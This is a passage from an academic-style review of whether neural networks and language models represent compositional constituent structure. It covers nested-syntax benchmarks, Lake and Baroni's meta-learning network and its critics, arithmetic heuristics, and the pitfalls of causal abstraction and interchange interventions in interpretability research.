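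The network's test error fell in steps, at values that Parley could calculate from the grammar. Probes linked each step to a new level of the tree appearing in the network's vectors. At first the network used only neighbouring tokens. Later its middle layers encoded the largest phrases, and the layers after them used this information to refine the prediction. The larger phrases help because two tokens can look like a phrase on their own but not fit into any complete sentence.

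Parley's grammar produces phrases within phrases, but it isn't recursive. Each level has its own set of symbols, so no phrase contains another of the same type, and every tree has the same depth. A network could learn this grammar with one mechanism for each level. In English, a noun phrase can contain another noun phrase, so a network with a separate mechanism for each level would have to learn the same rule again at each one.

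### Greater depths

If a network has a general rule for noun phrases, it should treat a noun phrase the same way however deeply it is nested. Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2025), in *Unraveling Syntax*, tested something similar in small transformers trained on recursive artificial grammars. A network's predictions for the same kind of phrase stayed the same after longer beginnings, but not after deeply nested ones. Deep nesting was rare in the training text, so the network could make accurate predictions overall without learning to treat phrases alike at every depth.

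Training on more nested examples can change this. *On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction* (2026) describes a different kind of model, driven entirely by local interactions, that handled very long flat expressions but failed on purely nested ones of depth two or more. When expressions with depths of two to four made up about 30% of the training data, the same design worked on purely nested expressions up to depth ten. But improving generalisation to greater depths weakened generalisation to greater lengths, and vice versa.

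*The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) tested language models with 9,720 questions about 360 English sentences, which contained one to six relative clauses, each nested inside the one before. Half the sentences were plausible, and the other half had the same structures but described unlikely events, such as a mailman seating a waiter. When three language models answered without writing out their reasoning, their accuracy fell from about 80% on sentences with one relative clause to between 24% and 52% on sentences with six.

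The simplest questions asked who did what to whom. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, got these results:

| Relative clauses | Plausible | Implausible | Plausible, with written reasoning | Implausible, with written reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 99.2% | 95.4% | 100.0% | 99.2% |
| 3 | 84.1% | 66.9% | 97.9% | 93.4% |
| 6 | 80.9% | 43.0% | 94.6% | 91.9% |

Madhusudan and colleagues conclude that models increasingly abandon structure for plausible guesses as sentences become more complex. That may be too strong, because a model could have an accurate but weak representation of the structure and use plausibility to settle doubtful cases. This would also widen the gap as nesting deepens. Many of the implausible sentences, such as "The bicycle that the airplane that the train pedaled past whistled at taxied", are also awkward in other ways.

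People find these sentences hard too. On plausible sentences with one to four clauses, volunteers scored 83%, 67%, 39% and 72%. Each figure comes from three people reading a single sentence, so the higher score at four clauses may mean only that that sentence was easier.

Newer models do better on difficult syntax. Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant tested seven kinds of difficult sentence in *Comparing human and language models sentence processing difficulties on complex structures*. Excluding garden-path sentences, which at first mislead the reader about their structure, GPT-5 answered 93.7% of questions correctly. The study's 2025 preprint reports that the strongest models do uniformly well on the difficult sentences and simpler versions of them, whereas people do worse on the difficult ones.

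### Too few steps or no general rule?

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a limited number of sequential steps before it produces the next token. A longer sentence doesn't add steps, because each layer can use only the results of the layers below it. As with long chains of assignments, a network may process several levels of nesting at once or use a shortcut. But if interpreting each phrase depends on first interpreting the phrase inside it, a sentence with enough nested phrases will need more steps than one pass through the layers allows. Writing out intermediate results removes this limit, because the model runs through all its layers again for each token it writes.

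Fodor and Pylyshyn, who defend the classical view, blamed people's trouble with deeply nested sentences on limited memory, not missing rules. Critics have used the distinction between competence (the rules a speaker knows) and performance (how well the speaker applies them) to dismiss language models as irrelevant to linguistic theory. Millière (2024) argues in *Language Models as Models of Language* that this may be premature. The distinction can also count in a network's favour. If someone fails on a nested sentence but succeeds with pencil and paper, we normally conclude that they knew the rule. Claude's improvement from 43.0% to 91.9% looks similar, especially since the same model produced both results.

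However, written reasoning might lead models to use a different method, rather than give them more space to apply the same one. All of Madhusudan and colleagues' sentences list the nouns first and then the verbs in reverse order, so the second noun always goes with the second verb from the end. A model could match them by counting nouns from the start and verbs from the end, without representing any phrases. The vectors that language models produce at full stops also seem to record positions counted from both ends. If models answer by counting, their errors should cluster on the nouns in the middle, where position signals are least precise in other tasks.

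Counting can't explain all the results. Edits to GPT-OSS that moved a word or a relative clause usually followed the grammar and not just word order. ChatGPT's deletions also followed phrase boundaries in ordinary newspaper sentences, where phrases vary in length. The evidence therefore suggests that networks represent nested phrases, at least to a modest depth, and also use position codes that can substitute for them when sentences follow a regular pattern.

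The evidence for recursion is weaker, perhaps because each layer of a transformer has its own weights. If one layer builds "the cat that the boy saw" and a later one puts it inside "the dog that the cat that the boy saw chased", the network needs two copies of the rule for relative clauses. Fodor and Pylyshyn would accept this if both copies did the same thing, but training has to produce each copy separately, and deeply nested sentences are rare. This could explain why Schulz and colleagues' networks treated deeply nested phrases differently. It would also fit the finding that directions learned from single-clause filler-gap sentences did not transfer strongly to sentences with two clauses. A model that writes out its reasoning comes closer to the classical picture, because the same layers operate again on their own output.

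The edits to GPT-OSS moved whole relative clauses, but only by changing the roles of individual words. A stronger test would move the phrase as a single unit. Researchers could find the model's representation of "the cat that the boy saw" when it is the subject of a simple sentence, insert it where the phrase should be two clauses deep in another sentence, and check whether the model correctly answers questions about both the cat and the boy.

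## Do a network's errors show that the structure is missing?

A classical rule applies by form, so its results should not depend on content. If a network solves a problem with one set of words but fails with another set in the same arrangement, critics of neural networks often conclude that it was never applying such a rule.

Concluding from a network's errors that the structure is missing assumes that only the rule affects the answer. A pocket calculator whose 7 key sometimes registers as a 1 adds by a general rule, yet it makes mistakes only on sums that contain a 7. Each wrong answer is the right answer to the sum the calculator registered. For example, it may give 26 for 27 + 5 because it has added 21 + 5. A device that had memorised a table of sums with some entries missing would also fail on particular numbers, but its wrong answers need not follow this pattern. We therefore have to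 know how a system came to make an error before we can tell what the error shows.

### A network trained to pick up rules

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, reported that they had successfully addressed Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. They used a small standard transformer with about 1.4 million parameters and a training method they call meta-learning for compositionality. The network trained on 100,000 episodes, each with its own randomly generated rules, so it had to learn to infer rules from examples.

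In these miniature languages, some made-up words stand for coloured circles and others transform the circles next to them. The main test language had four colour words, such as "dax" for red, and three function words:

- "Fep" repeats a colour three times, so "dax fep" is red red red.
- "Blicket" puts one colour on both sides of another, so "wif blicket dax" is green red green.
- "Kiki" swaps what comes before it with what comes after it, so "dax kiki lug" is blue red.

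The network received 14 worked examples and a new instruction, and had to produce the right circles without any change to its weights. One colour word appeared only by itself in the examples, so combining it with a function word was new. Lake and Baroni gave 25 people the same task.

| | People | Network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Correct when the answer was longer than any in the examples | 72.5% | 77.8% |
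| Share of errors that treated every word as a colour | 24.4% | 56.3% |

The network's figures come from sampling its answers according to their probabilities. When the network from the most systematic of ten training runs always gave its most probable answer, it got everything right.

Lake and Baroni trained the network to make human errors, so the similarity is less impressive than it looks. Some of the training answers were typical human mistakes, included at about the rate people make them. Lake and Baroni also trained a second version only on correct answers.

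The test was newer relative to the 14 examples than to the network's whole training. Vegner and colleagues use a scale that Robert Hadley proposed in 1994. A system is weakly systematic if it handles new sentences in which every word has a familiar position, and strongly systematic if it also handles words in positions they never had in training. Relative to the 14 examples, the test requires something close to strong systematicity. But over its whole training, the network had used the same few words in every position, with constantly changing meanings.

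*From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) gives a more sympathetic reading by distinguishing the process that adjusts a network's weights from the learning that a trained network does in its activations as it reads examples. Fodor and Pylyshyn may have been right that adjusting the weights doesn't favor compositional rules, but it can still produce a network whose learning from examples does favor them.

Lake and Baroni also tested their method on two standard benchmarks. Error rates were below 1% for new words and new combinations of words, but 100% for longer outputs and for three kinds of new sentence structure. They acknowledge that the method does not extend to languages unlike those in training.

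### Where the network fails

Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, found failures on tasks much closer to the network's training. They tested the version trained only on correct answers. They kept the worked examples but wrote 100 new instructions, and tried each with every assignment of words to colours. The network got 51 instructions right under every assignment, 24 under only some, and 25 under none.

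They looked closely at one instruction, which amounts to "red surround blue after blue thrice" when English replaces the made-up words. Blue is the colour that the examples show only by itself. The correct answer is three blues followed by red, blue, red. The network gave this answer for 46% of assignments. Another 24% of its answers fitted a different way of grouping the words, and 30% fitted no grouping. Yet it could do "blue surround blue after blue thrice", which has the same form.

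Lake suggested to Goodale and Mascarenhas that the fixed order of the examples might have caused the errors. Shuffling the examples raised the share of correct answers to 64% and cut the share of inexplicable answers to 14%. Goodale and Mascarenhas count this sensitivity to order as another failure of systematicity. With the examples in their fixed order, accuracy also depended on the colour used. It was 62% when the new colour was green and 16% when it was yellow.

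The effect of colour could be like the faulty 7 key, since a network that represents yellow poorly might still have a general rule. But a poorly represented colour can't explain the 25 instructions that failed under every assignment, because each word and colour changed from one assignment to the next. Something about the instructions' structure must have caused those failures.

Goodale and Mascarenhas also changed what "thrice" meant. In training, function words produced between two and eight circles, and the network could learn a word for repeating a colour any number of times in that range, though less well towards the upper end. It could not learn to repeat a colour nine times, or just once. It couldn't even copy the answer when the instruction was one of the worked examples. They see this as perhaps the most damning result. However, if the network can't copy nine circles, it may fail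 to repeat a colour nine times because it struggles to produce long answers, not because it can't learn the rule.

Goodale and Mascarenhas avoided that problem in a further experiment by training new networks without any rules of length four. These networks could not reliably learn to repeat a colour four times, even though their training included rules with shorter and longer outputs. A network with a general operation "repeat n times" should be able to fill that gap. These networks seem to have learned something closer to a separate operation for each number, so the failure would come from the procedure itself rather than from bad input to a general one.

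Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, re-examined Lake and Baroni's 200 validation languages. They found that 179 used a combination of function rules that had already appeared in training, if one ignores which word has which meaning. The network could therefore have memorised many of the combinations. On its three worst languages, it got only 41%, 52% and 54% of answers right. Judging by its name, the network was the one trained to imitate human mistakes, so it should have made some errors, but not that many.

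Woydt and colleagues distinguish between errors that follow from a consistent wrong assumption and erratic errors, which they consider much worse. The network made both kinds. In the language where it performed worst, one word meant "twice" and another "thrice", and the only example of "twice" also contained "thrice". The network often treated "twice" as if it meant "thrice", as a calculator might treat a 7 as a 1. In another language, the network usually grouped words differently from the grammar, but departed from this grouping in a few similar instructions for no apparent reason.

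### Inside a similar network

None of these tests involved looking inside the network. In *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization*, Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2025) looked inside a smaller transformer that got 98% of new episodes right on a related task.

Suppose the examples say that A is red, B is blue and D is pink, and that "A S D" gives pink red. The question is "B S A". Tang and colleagues found that the network answers roughly as follows:

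1. In the worked example, the first colour in the answer is pink, which belongs to D, the third item in "A S D". So the first colour of a new answer should come from the third item.
2. In the question, the third item is A. One attention head marks A with "third", and another passes this mark on to A's colour, red.
3. The head that produces the output looks for a colour marked "third", finds red, and copies it. The network then repeats the process for the next colour.

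The procedure depends on the items' positions, not their identities. When Tang and colleagues swapped the position information for A and B, the output head attended to blue instead of red, as predicted. The swap did not fully control the answer, because several heads do similar work.

A network trained much like Lake and Baroni's can therefore have a procedure that applies by form. But this doesn't explain the failures of the 2023 network, which may work differently. The circuit suggests where a mistake could occur. If the network marked red with "first" instead of "third", it could carry out every later step correctly and still give the wrong colour.

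### Adding without carrying

The addition taught in school is a clear example of a rule that ignores content, because it applies the same column-by-column steps, carrying when necessary, to all numbers. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin and colleagues (2024) found no such procedure in the language models they studied. Instead, many neurons each responded to a simple pattern, such as one of the numbers falling within a certain range, and made answers that fit the pattern more likely. The combined effect of these neurons usually made the correct sum the most likely answer, though no single neuron computed it.

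*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) reports a related method in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model estimated the size of the answer along one path, and along another it determined that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add to a number ending in 5. Combining the two gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one.

This method is partly compatible with a classical account. A classical system can do several things at once, and the last-digit path works for any two numbers with those endings. School addition also relies on a memorised table of single-digit sums. But the network's method lacks a step that repeats for each column, which is how the school method handles numbers of any length.

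Errors would be a poor way to tell whether the model applies the general rule or uses a method that doesn't contain it. If the model's estimate came out slightly too low, it would answer 85, and so would a child who knew the rule but forgot to carry the one.

McCoy and colleagues' filler-role equations for GPT-OSS nevertheless fit arithmetic problems well. This is compatible with the evidence for heuristics, because the equations describe how a model represents the problem and the heuristics describe how it computes the answer from that representation. A model could have well-defined constituents and still process them with a collection of special-case rules. But arithmetic was also where the equations failed on new pairs of number and position, so it is doubtful that a number has the same representation in every position.

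Millière and Buckner describe a similar combination in a transformer trained on Othello game records. Its internal vectors represent the state of the board, and editing how they represent one square changes the network's next move to one that is legal on the altered board. Yet the network seems to work out the board from many local and sometimes conflicting rules. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that mechanisms working in parallel make a language model's understanding radically different from a person's, even if the model has also found general principles.

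### Believable conclusions

Content affects people's reasoning too. People accept invalid arguments more often when the conclusion is believable. An example is the argument that all roses are flowers and some flowers fade quickly, so some roses fade quickly. It is invalid because the flowers that fade quickly might all be tulips. People also find it easier to check whether a rule has been broken when it concerns underage drinking than when it concerns letters and numbers.

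Language models show the same effects, according to a 2024 study by Lampinen and colleagues that Millière and Buckner summarise. The models reasoned more accurately when logic and believability agreed, and were biased in the same direction as people when the two conflicted. They were also less confident about problems that take people longer.

If such effects proved that a system had no formal rules, they would also prove that people have none. Some opponents of Fodor and Pylyshyn would welcome that conclusion, since they have always thought human reasoning is less rule-like than the classical picture suggests. A classicist has to say that people have the rules but something else interferes.

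There is some evidence of interference in language models. Millière and Buckner cite a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues, who found a circuit for syllogisms that works regardless of content. Knowledge stored elsewhere in the model can override this circuit when the logical conclusion conflicts with that knowledge. The rule may then receive the right input and produce the right result, even though the model gives the wrong answer.

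The experiments on GPT-OSS also suggest that its errors in logic arise after it has represented the problem. If random noise in its vectors had caused its mistakes on syllogisms, McCoy and colleagues' cleaner substitutes should have raised its accuracy, which hardly changed. A consistent distortion could still have caused the mistakes, because the equations behind the substitutes would have reproduced it.

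### When is an error only a slip?

The standard defence is that errors are failures of performance and not of competence: the network has the rule, but noise sometimes disrupts it.

Goodale and Mascarenhas reject this defence of Lake and Baroni's network. They tested the version trained only on correct answers, which would be the one to model competence if either did. If the aim is instead to imitate human performance, mistakes included, they think the work has little to do with Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument, which was about the system that produces the behaviour. Their first point is fair, but the errors could still come from noise, since a network trained on correct answers may represent some inputs inaccurately. They also didn't test people on the new instructions, though they strongly doubt that people would fail in the same way.

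The defence can excuse any error, but it becomes testable if researchers can find the internal value that the rule is supposed to use. Suppose a network with a circuit like the one Tang and colleagues found gives blue where it should give red. If the position mark on red is wrong, and correcting only that mark produces the right answer, then the procedure was sound and its input was corrupted. If the mark was already right, the fault lies in the procedure or in something that overrode it.

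Such a test needs controls, because an edit can insert the answer directly. The same correction should work for other colours, and putting the wrong mark into a successful run should produce the original mistake.

Nobody has reported this test for the failures that Goodale and Mascarenhas found, but related experiments suggest that both kinds of error occur. In the vision-language model that uses location as a tag, replacing weak tags recovered about half of the accuracy lost to shared features, so corrupted values explain many of those errors but not all. The networks trained with each word always in the same role scored near ceiling without any code that carried over to new roles. Those with small vocabularies failed when roles were exchanged, and noise doesn't explain these failures because the networks had no general rule that it could disrupt.

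A network's errors sometimes come from a flaw in the test. Vegner and colleagues discuss COGS, one of the benchmarks that Lake and Baroni used, in which a network translates sentences into logical formulas. Without changing the formulas' meanings, other researchers removed irrelevant symbols and broke an accidental link between a word's position and the number of its variable. The kinds of model that had failed on new sentence structures then did much better.

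### Right once, right every time

Scores from older models also go out of date. In 2023, GPT-4 got 58% on Lake and Baroni's task. In 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (May 2026). GPT-4's score is therefore weak evidence that today's models can't follow rules.

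Success on hard problems doesn't guarantee consistency on easy ones. Millière and Buckner note that models that can solve advanced mathematics problems have also failed on variations of trick questions, such as whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. A model might score 97% on easy questions with a single try at each, but only 86% when it has to get five close variants of each question right.

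Neither figure would show whether the model applies general rules. A collection of heuristics could also answer nearly all easy questions and so produce the higher figure. Random errors could produce a gap of this size even if the model used the same sound procedure every time. If it had a 97% chance of being right on each variant, and its errors were independent, it would get all five right 86% of the time.

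But the gap could also arise if the model always answered some variants correctly and always failed on others, as Lake and Baroni's network did with 25 of the 100 new instructions. Random slips would not produce that pattern, so failures that recur with the same variant point to a consistent misreading, a competing influence or a procedure that doesn't cover the case. We can tell which only by examining the model's internal states.

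## When does a good match show that the structure is really there?

Researchers who examine a model's internal states usually have a hypothesis about the steps that lead to its answers, and they must decide whether the states match it well enough to support it. The match might exist only in the researchers' labels, as Fodor and Pylyshyn's A&B node shows.

Causal abstraction is the most developed account of what a match requires. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) present it in *Causal Abstraction* as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability. An algorithm abstracts a network if the network's states can be mapped to the algorithm's variables so that corresponding interventions on the two have matching effects.

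### Swapping one variable

Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c. The hypothesis is that it first computes S = a + b and then S + c. Correct answers can't confirm this, because a network that starts with b + c gives the same ones. A researcher therefore picks out the state that supposedly holds S and performs an interchange intervention:

1. Run the network on 1, 2 and 3, the base input. According to the algorithm, S is 3 and the answer is 6.
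2. Run it on 4, 6 and 7, the source input. Now S is 10 and the answer is 17. Record the state that supposedly holds S.
3. Run the base input again, but insert the recorded state.
4. Make the same change in the algorithm. S becomes 10 and c is still 3, so the answer should be 13.

This is patching, with an algorithm to supply the prediction. The numbers are chosen so that each rival hypothesis about the inserted state predicts a different answer:

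| What the inserted state holds | Answer after the swap |
| --- | --- |
| a + b | 10 + 3 = 13 |
| a alone | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| b alone | 1 + 6 + 3 = 10 |
| b + c | 1 + 13 = 14 |
| The final answer | 17 |
| Nothing that later layers use | 6 |

A single 13 could be a coincidence, so researchers repeat the swap with many pairs of inputs. Interchange accuracy is the percentage of swaps after which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. An exact abstraction needs 100%, and Geiger and colleagues treat lower scores as degrees of approximation. Only an exact match could count as implementation by Guarini's strict definition.

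The mapping may ignore differences that don't matter to the algorithm. For example, the network's states for 4 + 6 and 3 + 7 can differ, as long as each has the effect of a 10.

### Searching for the right subspace

The value of S may be spread over many units that also hold other information. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a layer that stores two inputs in coordinates rotated by 20 degrees. Neither of the layer's two units holds either input by itself, but rotating the coordinates back recovers both.

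Distributed alignment search looks for such a rotation automatically. Boguraev and colleagues used it to find a single direction, but the researcher can also let a variable occupy several dimensions. The program swaps that many rotated coordinates between the base run and the source run. Training then adjusts the rotation, while leaving the network's weights fixed, to bring the network's answers closer to the algorithm's predictions.

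The search therefore looks for whatever makes the answers match, and with enough freedom it may succeed even if the network does not use the algorithm.

### Matching any network to any algorithm

A rotation is a very restricted kind of mapping, and the definition of causal abstraction doesn't demand one. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a restriction, every algorithm for a task abstracts every network that meets five conditions:

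- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs produce different states in every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
- In every layer, each possible output has some state that would lead to it.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network performs the task correctly.

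The theorem covers interventions that insert only values produced by real inputs, the kind researchers normally use. Sutter and colleagues consider the conditions reasonable for language models but acknowledge that some networks violate the second or third.

The adding network shows roughly why the theorem holds. Suppose the network really starts by adding b and c. Its state for 4, 6 and 7 differs from its state for any other input, so a sufficiently complicated map can assign S = 10 to that state. To insert this 10 into the run on 1, 2 and 3, the map needs a state that leads to the answer 13. The third condition guarantees that one exists, so the swap works, with the map adding 4 and 6 instead of the network.

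Such a map might exist but be impossible to find in practice, so Sutter and colleagues tried to train some. They used reversible neural networks as maps and first applied them to a small network that received two pairs of objects and decided whether both pairs were equal or both unequal. With rotations, the match to the obvious algorithm became much worse in the third layer. The more flexible maps gave a nearly perfect match in every layer, which removed the apparent evidence about where the network computed its variables. The most complex maps achieved a match of over 80% even on a network with random weights.

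They also tested Pythia language models on a names task like the one Merullo and colleagues used, in which the right answer is the name that hasn't been repeated. The algorithm determines the order in which the names recur, then picks one. Models with 31 and 70 million parameters never learned the task, but flexible maps could still align them with the algorithm. Interchange accuracy was 100% in untrained models of every size. These models don't meet the fifth condition, so the problem also arises in cases the theorem doesn't cover.

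Some matches failed. An algorithm that begins by copying the first object scored about 50% with every kind of map, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the maps being too small. Linear maps also gave more plausible results on the language task, where their accuracy rose roughly in step with the 410-million-parameter model's own accuracy as it trained.

An unrestricted search can find a variable anywhere, which suggests restricting researchers to linear maps. But a linear search might miss any variables that networks encode non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite studies in which language models represent days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix. They know of no principled way to choose a restriction between these two extremes.

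### An older worry about computation

Philosophers encountered a similar problem with physical objects. In the late 1980s, Hilary Putnam argued that a rock implements every finite automaton, which is a simple abstract machine that moves between a fixed number of states. Because the rock's exact physical state is different at every moment, one can label its successive states A, B, A, B, and the rock will have gone through the same sequence as a machine that alternates between A and B. John Searle similarly suggested that, by the usual definition of computation, the wall behind him was running a word processor.

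A common reply, which Chalmers helped develop, is that a genuine implementation must also have the right counterfactuals. A machine in state A would have done something different if it had been in state B, and labels attached to the rock's actual history don't establish this. Causal abstraction uses interchange interventions to test what would have happened. But Sutter and colleagues' theorem shows that getting the counterfactuals right is too easy if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated.

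Much of the evidence for constituents in networks doesn't depend on such freedom. McCoy and colleagues fitted their equations to a network's vectors rather than its answers, so whether an edit succeeded had no effect on the fit. Li and Webb only exchanged averages. Boguraev and colleagues' result is more exposed to the problem because they trained their directions for their effect on the model's output. But each was only a single direction, and they tested it on other constructions.

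### Success by an unused pathway

Even a single direction can mislead. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) illustrate this with a network that copies a number x to its output through three hidden units. The first and third units hold x, and the second always holds 0. The output is 0 times the first unit, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third. Only the third unit contributes to the output, because the first is disconnected from it and the second is connected but dormant.

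Suppose the original run has x = 1 and hidden state (1, 0, 1), while the source run has x = 5 and hidden state (5, 0, 5). Patching the third unit changes the output to 5, as it should. Patching along the direction that points equally towards the first two units also gives 5, because it changes the state to (3, 2, 1), and 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The first unit differs between the two runs, and the patch transfers part of that difference to the second unit, which is 0 in every ordinary run. A researcher who looked only at the output would conclude that this direction carries x to the output, though it normally contributes nothing.

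Makelov and colleagues argue that the same thing happens in GPT-2 Small when it decides which of two names to give. They searched for a direction that encodes which name came first, both inside the component of one layer that processes each position separately and in the residual stream just after it. That component compresses 3,072 numbers to 768 on output, so at least 2,304 of its internal dimensions are disconnected and have no effect on anything later.

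Each edit was scored by how much it reduced the model's preference for the right name. A 100% reduction means that, on average, the model no longer prefers the right name, and a larger reduction means it tends to prefer the wrong one.

| Edit | Reduction in preference | Interchange accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Component: all of its activity | −8% | 0.0% |
| Component: direction found by search | 46.7% | 4.2% |
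| Component: same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Residual stream: direction found by search | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream: same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Replacing all of the component's activity had none of the intended effect. If the component normally passed on the order of the names, this should have had at least as much effect as replacing its activity along one direction. The direction in the residual stream, by contrast, kept most of its influence after Makelov and colleagues removed its disconnected part, and they accept it as faithful to how the model works.

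Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed distributed alignment search, disagreed in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They consider an interchange accuracy of 4.2% a failure to find anything, so there was no convincing result to mislead anyone. They also note that the preference measure can reach about 50% when the probability of the right name falls only from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure by arguing that several components often contribute to one behavior, and that three effects of this size would together change the answer.

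The reply also challenges the practice of removing a direction's disconnected part and checking whether the effect survives. In the three-unit network, even the third unit fails this test, because part of its direction makes no difference to the output and patching only the rest gives 1.8 instead of 5.

That calculation leaves the remaining part at its reduced length. Scaling it back up to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues did for GPT-2, makes the output 5 again, but the misleading direction also gives 5 when rescaled. In a network this small, the test therefore can't distinguish the two directions, with or without rescaling.

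Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion". They argue that a network's ordinary activity will vary in directions that later components ignore, and that interpretability methods should discover such facts. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction between faithful and misleading directions artificial in the toy network, because rotating the hidden layer can swap the two. They think GPT-2 is different because a comparable rotation would have to mix separate components.

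The effect matters for constituency, whatever it is called, because the classical claim is that constituents cause a system's ordinary behaviour. An edit that works only by activating a dormant pathway is no evidence for that claim. Wu and colleagues' criticisms do show that GPT-2 is a weak example of the effect. A stronger example would combine high interchange accuracy with evidence that the edited direction normally does nothing.

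### What protects against a false match?

Choosing a simple kind of mapping in advance limits the spurious matches a search can produce, but a match still isn't conclusive, because even a linear map can perform part of the algorithm's computation. Suppose a network stores a, b and c in three separate units and adds them all in one step. Patching along the direction that points equally towards the first two units can replace their sum, 3, with 10 from another input. This turns (1, 2, 3) into (4.5, 5.5, 3), and the network outputs 13, the same answer as an algorithm that first computes S = a + b would give after the same replacement. But patching along the direction that points equally towards the last two units matches an algorithm that first computes b + c just as well. The network computes neither sum as a separate step. Researchers should therefore test rival algorithms too, and treat a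 match as evidence for one of them only if the others match less well.

Control networks help show how much of a match comes from the method. The obvious control is an untrained network, and Sutter and colleagues' 100% scores on such networks show that a flexible map can produce a perfect match without any learned structure. A more demanding control is a network that performs the task without the structure in question, such as McCoy and colleagues' network with random codes. That network passed their substitution test on familiar pairs, so passing the test on those pairs does not show that the structure is there.

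Testing a map on new examples is useful only if they contain fillers, or combinations of fillers and roles, that weren't in its training data. Sutter and colleagues' maps did well on new sentences with familiar names, but interchange accuracy was low when the training and test sentences had no names in common. Similarly, Kumon and Yanaka found that directions learned by distributed alignment search failed with new vocabulary. Wu and colleagues criticise another of Makelov and colleagues' experiments on these grounds, because it trained a direction on a single pair of facts and didn't test it on any others. A map that works for new fillers can't rely on a separate adjustment for each one. The test that withheld filler-role pairs from McCoy and colleagues' equations applies the same principle to combinations.

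A hypothesis about a network's variables should also predict the network's mistakes, just as knowing that the 7 key is faulty lets us predict the calculator's. A map fitted only to correct behaviour is unlikely to do this by chance. But the hypothesis has to predict individual mistakes, because two processes with the same error rate can go wrong on different questions.

### Unit tests for concepts

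Charles Lovering and Ellie Pavlick tried several of these ideas together in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022), which turned requirements from Fodor's 1998 theory of concepts into four unit tests. In software engineering, a unit test is a small check that one part of a program does its job. Lovering and Pavlick used pictures of simple shapes in 18 classes with made-up names. Each class combined a layout, a shape and a type of outline, so "dax" might mean horizontal, oval and smooth. They tested five image networks, three of which had already been trained on other images.

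| Test | What a network has to do | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grounded | Change its label when the relevant feature of the picture changes, and only then | Passed, at about 98% |
| Same type | Represent "vertical" alike in ovals and rectangles, so that one probe recognises both | Largely passed |
| Modular | Keep shape and outline readable after researchers erase layout | Largely passed |
| Causal | Lose the ability to tell layouts apart when naming classes, after researchers erase layout | All five failed |

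The second test is close to the classical condition that the same constituent recurs in different representations. The probe's accuracy on new classes was about 75% when it had trained on only one class for each value of a feature, and higher when it had trained on more.

The networks failed the causal test, which matters most here, even though the same erasure had worked in the modular test. After the erasure, a probe could no longer detect the layout, but the classifier still distinguished classes that differed in layout. Lovering and Pavlick suggest that the networks may have a separate symbol for "horizontal oval" in addition to those for "horizontal" and "oval", and use only the combined symbol for naming, which would resemble the A&B node. Another possibility is that the erasure was incomplete. It removed only the most prominent linear direction for each feature, and removing more directions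 also damaged everything else.

They then looked for a causal link in the networks' errors. If a layer represents an oval as a rectangle, a classifier reading that layer should choose the class that has a rectangle instead. Overall error rates were close to this prediction, but in most networks the probe's and classifier's errors on individual pictures didn't match until the final layer. The result is inconclusive, because a probe and a classifier that both lack information about shape may make different errors by chance.

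Lovering and Pavlick acknowledge that passing all four tests would not establish constituent structure of the kind in "John loves Mary". Their concepts are conjunctions, in which order makes no difference. The edits to GPT-OSS were a harder test because they changed a word's role, and they usually produced the predicted sentence.

### Systematic behaviour and systematic representations

These methods are needed because behaviour alone can't settle the question. Vegner and colleagues point out that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument was about systematic representations, while most benchmarks measure systematic behaviour. How much passing a benchmark tells us about a network's representations depends on whether the network could pass without systematic ones.

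Psychologists have mistaken an animal's success on a task for evidence of a concept. In one task, an animal sees two matching shapes and must choose another matching pair over a mismatched one. Success seems to require a concept of sameness, but some animals were responding to how much variety each set contained. Neural networks can also succeed without the structure a task seems to require. In a 2024 study by Vafa and colleagues, cited by Vegner and colleagues, a transformer trained on Manhattan taxi journeys was excellent at predicting the next turn. Yet its implicit map of the city contained impossible roads, and it produced far fewer valid routes when the researchers forced it to take detours.

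Vegner and colleagues distinguish three cases:

- A network succeeds on a test that doesn't require systematicity. This is no evidence about its representations.
- A network succeeds on a test that does require it. Fodor and Pylyshyn would infer systematic representations, but proving that they exist means looking inside.
- A network fails such a test. It may lack systematic representations, or have them and be unable to use them.

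It is often hard to tell whether a test requires systematicity from a large pretrained model, because nobody outside the developer knows what the model was trained on. Vegner and colleagues therefore suggest limiting strong claims about systematic behaviour to networks whose training data researchers control.

They add that a network with systematic behaviour and no systematic representations would overcome Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. Sutter and colleagues' theorem implies that such a network would be hard to identify. If a linear search finds no constituents, a classicist can reply that the network encodes them non-linearly, and a sufficiently flexible map will then find them. To show that constituents are absent, researchers would have to agree on how complicated a map can be before it starts to supply the structure itself.

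## Do the findings point to a classical system, an approximation to one, or something else?

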